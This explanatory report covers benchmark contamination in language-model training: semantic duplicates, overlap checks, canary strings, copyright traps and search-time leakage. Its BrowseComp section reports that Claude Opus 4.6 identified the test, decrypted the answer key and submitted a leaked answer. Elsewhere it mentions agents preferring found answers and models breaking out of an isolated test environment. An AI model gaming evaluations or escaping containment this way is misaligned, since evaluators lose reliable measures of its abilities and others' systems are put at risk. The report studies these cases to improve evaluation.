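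Comparing embeddings takes a lot of compute at scale. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, along with all of the smaller datasets for later training, in about two days on eight H100 chips. At that speed, the whole collection would need about 1,600 chip-days, which a laboratory with a thousand such chips could finish in less than two days. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), however, calls the method computationally prohibitive for large datasets and says that n-gram matching still dominates in practice.

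### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same approach to Olmo 3, which they chose because its training data is public. They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training items that would teach a model enough to solve a test item. These include harder problems whose solutions also solve the test problem. For each test problem, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. One Gemini model judged every pair, and a stronger one reviewed the pairs the first labelled as duplicates.

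Among the 100 closest texts per dataset, the researchers found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming. The search probably undercounted duplicates. In a check against 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. When the training problem covered the test problem as a special case, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.

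The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because its problems are so basic. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and the duplicate is a one-line C function written to compute it. Any large collection of code will contain something like this. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but their solutions used the same algorithm. Many people would call that practice rather than contamination.

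The researchers then ran reconstructions of published checks on the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Check | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All of these and three other methods | 10.87% | 0.57% |

String matching fails on semantic duplicates, but these percentages don't measure how much contamination the checks would remove from raw data. The Olmo team had already cleaned part of this data, so some of the easiest copies were gone before the test. Most of the remaining pairs have quite different wording, so no string check should be expected to find them.

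A small trained model could do much of the larger judges' labeling. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small models on the judges' labels. On new pairs, 97–98% of the pairs these models marked as duplicates matched the judges' labels, and the models found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP.

### Do the duplicates raise scores?

The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. To measure the effect of duplicates at this realistic rate, they trained three models using MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries that a model has to solve. MuSR had no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so they generated new stories with the same solutions. They added four of these stories for each of 125 mysteries to a training set of 10,000 examples, then tested the models on those mysteries and the other 125.

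| Model | Gain on mysteries with duplicates | Gain on the other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The gains are measured against the same models trained for ten rounds without duplicates. The improvement on the other mysteries is striking because it would remain even if every duplicated question were removed from the test. For Olmo, however, the clean model's score on those mysteries fell from 57.4% after five rounds to 51.0% after ten. The contaminated model reached 62.4%, only 5 points above the clean model's better score.

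The rate is also realistic only for MBPP, the test it comes from and the one with the most duplicates. The researchers applied it to a test for which they had found none. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also meant that 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries in the test's style, so part of the gain could come from learning how such stories work.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on similar text was enough to raise scores by training Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to each test. On MuSR, the score went from 66.0% to 68.6% with one dataset and to 65.3% with another, compared with about 87% after training on duplicates. The score on MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, and the score on the logic-puzzle test ZebraLogic fell.

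This rules out the idea that any vaguely related text would help. More similar text might still help, but this wasn't tested because Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. The highest similarity score was about 0.4, far below the 0.8 at which most MBPP and CodeForces matches were duplicates. Similar text was easier to find for MBPP, but the difference in results was small. Models trained on duplicates scored 53.6% on problems whose duplicates they had not seen, about 5 points above the models trained on similar text, with a standard error of roughly 3.5 points on each score.

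The researchers call the gains shallow because they mostly did not carry over to related tests. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance both before and after training on the detective stories they used as a comparison for MuSR, so that test could hardly have shown an improvement. The gain did carry over in programming, where training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have become better at programming in general, not just at MBPP.

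### Exact copies that got through

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning. For puzzles with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies are the likely cause. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

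Any common overlap rule could have found verbatim copies. The Olmo team had concentrated its decontamination on an earlier stage because previous research suggested that memorisation is strongest near the end of pretraining. The failure therefore shows the need to search every dataset, including those that developers add late, more than any weakness in string matching.

### Rewording is not misspelling

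A check that misses the reworded questions used in the experiments above may still catch misspelled ones. A misspelled copy usually keeps many short runs of the original text, while a fully reworded copy keeps almost none, so a developer can find the misspelled copy by searching for shorter runs or allowing a few mismatches. A model could also learn different things from the two kinds of copy. In memorisation experiments by Shilov's team, altered copies with most of their tokens intact reinforced memory of the exact wording much more than paraphrases did.

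Checks on meaning may miss copies that contain wrong characters. The sentence-embedding models that Tao and colleagues tested performed poorly on text with such errors. An embedding search could therefore fail to retrieve a badly scanned test question, and the language model in the second step would never receive it. A developer who replaced an overlap check with an embedding search, instead of using both, might catch more reworded copies but fewer misspelled ones.

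No published study appears to have run the standard overlap checks on test questions with known rates of typos or scanning errors. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that formatting differences let some test documents through its checks for Claude Opus 4.5. On one problem from the mathematics competition AIME, the model's working led to the fraction 27903/32768, and the final step was to add the numerator and denominator, which makes 60,671. The model instead answered 237, which was correct. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and its investigation found reworded AIME questions and solutions still in the training data. Anthropic does not report how many documents its checks missed because of formatting and how many because of rewording.

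Spiesberger and colleagues classed 15.3% of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, or about 176, as almost word-for-word copies. All the checks together removed 125 pairs. Even if all of those were near-copies, a rough estimate is that the checks missed at least 50 others. The researchers do not say how the texts in the missed pairs differed, so the differences could be missing sections or new formatting as easily as typos.

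### How much contamination changes scores

OpenAI's own analyses suggest that contamination matters little. The company compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on the questions that had no overlap with the training data. The check flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed when the flagged questions were removed. One exception was PIQA, a test of everyday physics, on which the score fell by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were easier. It also found very little effect for GPT-4.

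These comparisons are reassuring about the copies the checks found, but they can hide the effect of copies the checks missed. Suppose 30% of a test's questions leaked, and a leak raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. The overall score is then 66%, which is 6 points too high. If the overlap check finds only a third of the leaked questions, the supposedly clean questions still score 64.4%, and the developer sees a difference of 1.6 points. If duplicates also raise scores on other questions from the same test, as they did on MuSR, the comparison hides even more of the effect.

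Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what they added. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models had to write out full solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to their scores, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. With 3,162 copies, the models solved nearly every problem.

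These gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The largest model never solved more than two of the 5,000 reworded problems, however many copies of the originals it had trained on. Adding randomness to the models' word choices also lowered scores, by up to a factor of 40 for heavily contaminated models at a common setting.

In the two studies of reworded questions, by contrast, models learned from one wording and answered in another. The results most likely differ because the models differed in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition problems without contamination, so contamination could only help it recite. The models in the other studies had 7 to 13 billion parameters and could already solve some of the test problems, so they could connect a reworded question with its answer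 or learn a method from it.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, but among the models compared, the larger ones also lost this advantage more easily with further training on fresh text. It is unclear whether the effect depends on the number of copies or on their share of the training data. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training tokens. The same share of a 30-trillion-token training set would be over 400,000 copies, far more than a developer is likely to include by accident.

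## Canary strings and web blocklists in deployed systems

Searching for a canary takes very little work because the test's creator has already marked the files. Unlike an overlap check, the search doesn't require a copy of the test.

### Filtering and detection

A developer can search for a canary string to filter a test out of the training data, but this works only if every copy of the test carries the string in a form that the search matches and the developer searches every dataset. After training, an auditor can check for contamination by asking the model to produce the string. This works only if the model has memorised the string, which usually takes many copies, and can't look it up during the conversation.

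An auditor who finds no sign of the canary in a model can't conclude that the filter worked, because the model may have seen the canary too rarely to memorise it, or may need a differently worded question. In one informal test, GPT-4o-mini made up a short string when asked for the canary of "BIG-BENCH", but recognised the benchmark once the tester wrote its name correctly, as "BIG-bench".

### The BIG-bench canary

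BIG-bench introduced its canary, a unique hexadecimal string, in 2022. The string is meant to appear both in the tests and in discussions of them. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many later test creators included the original string in their own canaries, so that a developer who filters only for the BIG-bench canary also removes lesser-known tests.

Several models can nevertheless recite the string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a short blog note, names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the later chat training. Llama 3.1 405B gave the correct string at the third prompt. The tester had switched from Meta's own chat site to another one because Meta's site searched the web for the answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the string, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude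 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5. These tests are all informal but easy to repeat.

If a model without web access outputs the correct canary string, its training data almost certainly contained it. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so guessing it is practically impossible.

It is much less clear what else the model saw, because the canary also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. A model could have learned it there without seeing any test questions. Many tests also share the string, so reciting it doesn't show which of them leaked. An auditor would learn more by asking the model for the part of a canary that is unique to one test.

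There is direct evidence that test material leaked into GPT-4's training data. The blog note quotes a finding that GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of code for 4 of 19 BIG-bench tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench were in the training data, and left BIG-bench out of its results. This evidence doesn't show how much the leak would have raised GPT-4's scores. One of the four tasks is simple arithmetic, where recalling the test's code would hardly help a model that can already add.

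The string alone doesn't support the Gemini post's conclusion that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data. Google does not filter out documents with canaries, so Gemini would probably have learned the string from discussions of it even if Google had removed every test question. The result is more informative for Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic does filter out such documents. It suggests that some documents with the string got past the filter, though not necessarily documents with test answers.

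OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) presents a stronger kind of evidence, based on leaked test content. OpenAI stopped using this programming test because some tasks were flawed and others had leaked into training data. The contamination discussion covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### What Google and Anthropic say they do

Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter out pages with canaries and looks for the test questions instead. This should catch a question quoted in a blog post, or a transcript of a model working on it, even if the page has no canary. Orr considers this stronger than canary filtering, though he would prefer to do both.

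*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's approach of searching for test questions is weaker than searching for the shared canary string. Searching for questions protects only the tests that Google has copies of, while a canary search also removes tests that Google doesn't know about. A canary search also works when the questions are noisy or reworded, because it doesn't depend on their wording.

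Searching for the canary string and also checking documents against benchmark questions seems clearly better than doing only one. Searching for one fixed string takes little computation compared with checking every document against thousands of questions. The main drawback is losing some harmless discussion of AI evaluation, but people who put the canary in a blog post are asking for that post to be excluded.

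According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic filtered out documents containing the BIG-bench canary or one from the Alignment Research Center, in some cases along with associated documents. Anthropic also asked people who write tests to attach canaries to them, and people who run tests to attach canaries to the models' answers. The answers need canaries because a page of worked answers can leak a test just as well as the original file.

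Anthropic gave less detail about canary filtering in later cards. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, it referred readers to the earlier description. In the Claude Opus 5 card, from July 2026, it listed deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning training data but didn't mention canaries. It used the same wording in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Opus 4.6 card also has this wording in its section on training data, so the wording is weak evidence that Anthropic has stopped filtering for canaries. But outsiders can't tell from the newer cards whether the filter is still in use.

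### How a canary fails

People often copy a test without its canary. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found many such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, including copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA whose uploaders had removed the canary. Users have to request access to the original versions of both tests, but anyone who gets access can upload an open copy.

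Other leaked text never contained a canary. The AIME questions found in Claude Opus 4.5's training data come from a mathematics competition for school students, which has no reason to include one. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a related problem with tests based on published sources. If someone writes a private medical test from published case reports, a model may know the answers from the reports, which would not contain a canary.

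A canary is also useless if the developer doesn't search for it. In all of these cases the questions can be free of noise, so a model needs no special ability to read them. Larger models may memorise more of what they see, but that is unrelated to noise.

Noise affects a canary search only when it damages the canary itself. If a scanner misreads a digit or a PDF converter breaks the string across two lines, an exact search misses the document. The questions on the same page may be just as damaged, but a capable model can still restore many of them from context. This is the only case in which a larger model's better recovery makes a failed canary search more harmful.

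It is also the easiest case to fix. Removing spaces, hyphens and line breaks before the search handles most formatting damage. For wrong or missing digits, a developer can search for each half of the string separately. If noise replaces 5% of the digits, all 32 survive 19% of the time, but at least one half survives 69% of the time. Sixteen hexadecimal digits are enough to identify a canary, because a particular run of 16 has only about a 5-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident in 100 trillion random digits.

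Truncation is harder to deal with when it removes the canary completely. If a developer cuts a long file into ten pieces and the canary appears only at the top, a search will find the first piece and miss the other nine. To catch them all, the developer has to search before cutting or keep track of which pieces belong together. This is one reason to drop documents associated with a match, as Anthropic does.

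A model could even learn the original string from damaged copies alone. Suppose the training data contains 100 copies of a 36-character canary, and noise has altered 5% of their characters at random. A filter that looks for exact matches would remove about 16 intact copies and leave 84 damaged ones. At any given position, about 94% of the damaged copies would still have the right character. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, altered copies of a passage reinforced one another in a model's memory, but the passages were ordinary prose, and nobody seems to have tested random strings. This could explain the Claude Opus 4.5 case, though a dataset that nobody searched is a simpler explanation.

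### Copyright traps

Authors who want to know whether a developer has trained a model on their work can plant a different kind of marker. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted made-up passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that included them. They tested whether the model predicted these passages better than similar ones it hadn't seen. For long passages repeated many times, the test had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

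An AUC of 0.75 isn't enough to accuse anyone on the basis of one trap. Several traps would give a clearer answer. If their scores were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging ten of them would raise the AUC to about 0.98.

Deduplication is likely to remove a passage that repeats many times word for word. Shilov and colleagues therefore designed fuzzy traps, in which each copy differs slightly. When they replaced four tokens in each copy, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. When they chose which tokens to replace so that the copies shared as little unbroken text as possible, the model memorised the copies about as well, and deduplication would be very unlikely to remove them. The 0.90 and 0.87 come from adding traps during further training of an existing model, so they aren't comparable with the 0.75.

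Fuzzy traps are more robust than canaries for detection, because changing a few words barely weakens them. But they can't replace canaries for filtering, which requires a marker that a cooperative developer can easily find. Traps have to be hard to find, or a developer could remove them and keep the rest of the book. A test creator could reasonably use both. Checking for a trap, however, requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which companies often don't provide for their closed models, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot for a canary.

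### Answers on the open web

None of this helps if the model can search the web during the test. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to which remedies fail against each. Keeping a test private deals with only one type. No precaution with training data stops a model from finding answers during a run. Those answers depend on the particular run, so the test's creators can't rule them out in advance, and whoever runs the test has to check the record of every run.

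Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened with three search agents from Perplexity in mid-2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

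For each of the three agents, this happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% of those in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% of those in GPQA. In some logs, an agent explicitly chose the answer it had found over the one it had calculated.

The count is itself a lexical check. It misses copies on other sites and copies with unexpected names. For Humanity's Last Exam it looks only for the letters "hle", so it would count a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its name as a leak.

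Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the contaminated questions by about 15%. This is better evidence than comparing contaminated questions with the others, which may be harder. But so few questions were contaminated that the effect on the full Humanity's Last Exam score is at most about half a point.

Blocking one site leaves the rest of the web searchable. In another experiment, the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that newer pages on other sites also helped. Some of those pages may have leaked answers and others may have contained useful new information, but the experiment can't separate these effects. Perplexity's date filter also depends on page data that is sometimes missing.

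Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a technical limitation was protecting the scores, and that protection would end once the tools could read the previews.

A list of blocked addresses also becomes less effective over time. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that most leaked test material was on a small number of sites, so blocking those sites helps a lot at first. But the listed links soon expired, while the content spread elsewhere.

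In a study of medical questions, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds two checks to address matching. It measures the longest string that a question shares with the retrieved text, and it uses a language model to judge whether that text contains the answer. A misspelled copy of a question at an unknown address could easily pass the address and string checks, but the language model could still catch it if it reads every page.

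### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on questions designed for searching, such as those in BrowseComp. This OpenAI test has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The published answers are encrypted, but the key is in public code.

In two of the 1,266 BrowseComp tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, which is based on a report from Anthropic. In one case, the model spent about 30 million tokens on ordinary searches in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it raised the possibility that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It then went through possible tests, identified BrowseComp, located the key and wrote a program to decrypt the answers.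 In one of the two cases it confirmed the decrypted answer with a normal search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

The model tried the same thing in 16 other tasks and failed, for example because a file was in the wrong format or a site required a login. Anthropic sees the behaviour as a warning about how far a model may go to complete a long, difficult task, but doesn't classify it as a security problem because nobody had restricted how the model could search.

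The text in this case was encoded rather than noisy, because anyone with the key can restore it exactly. Opus 4.6 relied on its ability to search persistently and write code, and did not guess the answers from damaged text. A model much worse at reading misspellings could have run the same program. The case resembles the others in that a check for the questions or answers in retrieved pages would have found nothing in the encrypted file.

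The effect on the scores was small. Anthropic improved its method of detecting unintended solutions and corrected the results for two models in the changelogs of their system cards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from each model's system card.

| Model and setup | Newly flagged solutions | Correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
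| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | re-run, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | re-run, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The two decrypted answers were among the 11 solutions flagged for Opus 4.6 with several agents. Anthropic added the known leaks to its blocklist and re-ran the questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, so it either didn't need the leaks or found others that Anthropic had missed. Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been 85.9%.

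The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% for several agents and 0.24% for one. These rates match the 11 and 3 flagged solutions, so they cover unintended solutions of all kinds. The 18 decryption attempts, successful or not, would be 1.4% of the tasks.

Angulo and colleagues argue that tests become less trustworthy as agents become more capable, but the table doesn't show a simple trend. With one agent, the more capable Opus had fewer newly flagged solutions than Sonnet, but using several agents raised Opus's number much more than Sonnet's. The numbers are too small to conclude much, but the amount of searching may matter as much as the model's ability.

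### What a blocklist looks like now

Anthropic printed two blocklists in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The one for Humanity's Last Exam has 54 patterns. Some cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and several homework-help services. Others cover a single paper, social media post or forum thread, and one covers part of a shopping site. The program converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes, and blocks the address if it contains any of the patterns.

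This normalisation prevents trivial misses but not the main kind, where the same text appears at another address, such as a copy of a blocked forum thread on an unlisted site. The matching also causes some false blocks. For example, one pattern is a short form of Hugging Face's address, which also matches any ".com" domain whose name ends in the same two letters.

The BrowseComp list has only 14 patterns, but an extra rule blocks any page containing the word "browsecomp", so the name of the test works like a canary. The rule catches discussions of the test at unlisted addresses, but it misses pages that quote the questions without naming the test or that write the name as two words.

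For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic supplemented its blocklist by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 and flag those in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have found an answer online. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A model that reads transcripts for meaning could in principle also notice a misspelled or reworded answer page, although Anthropic doesn't report any such case.

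A tester can avoid blocklists by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of pages. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5, does this with about 100,000 human-checked documents. The tester then controls what the model can find, but the search is less realistic. This control still depends on the model staying inside the test environment. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into other companies' systems, though the testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings.
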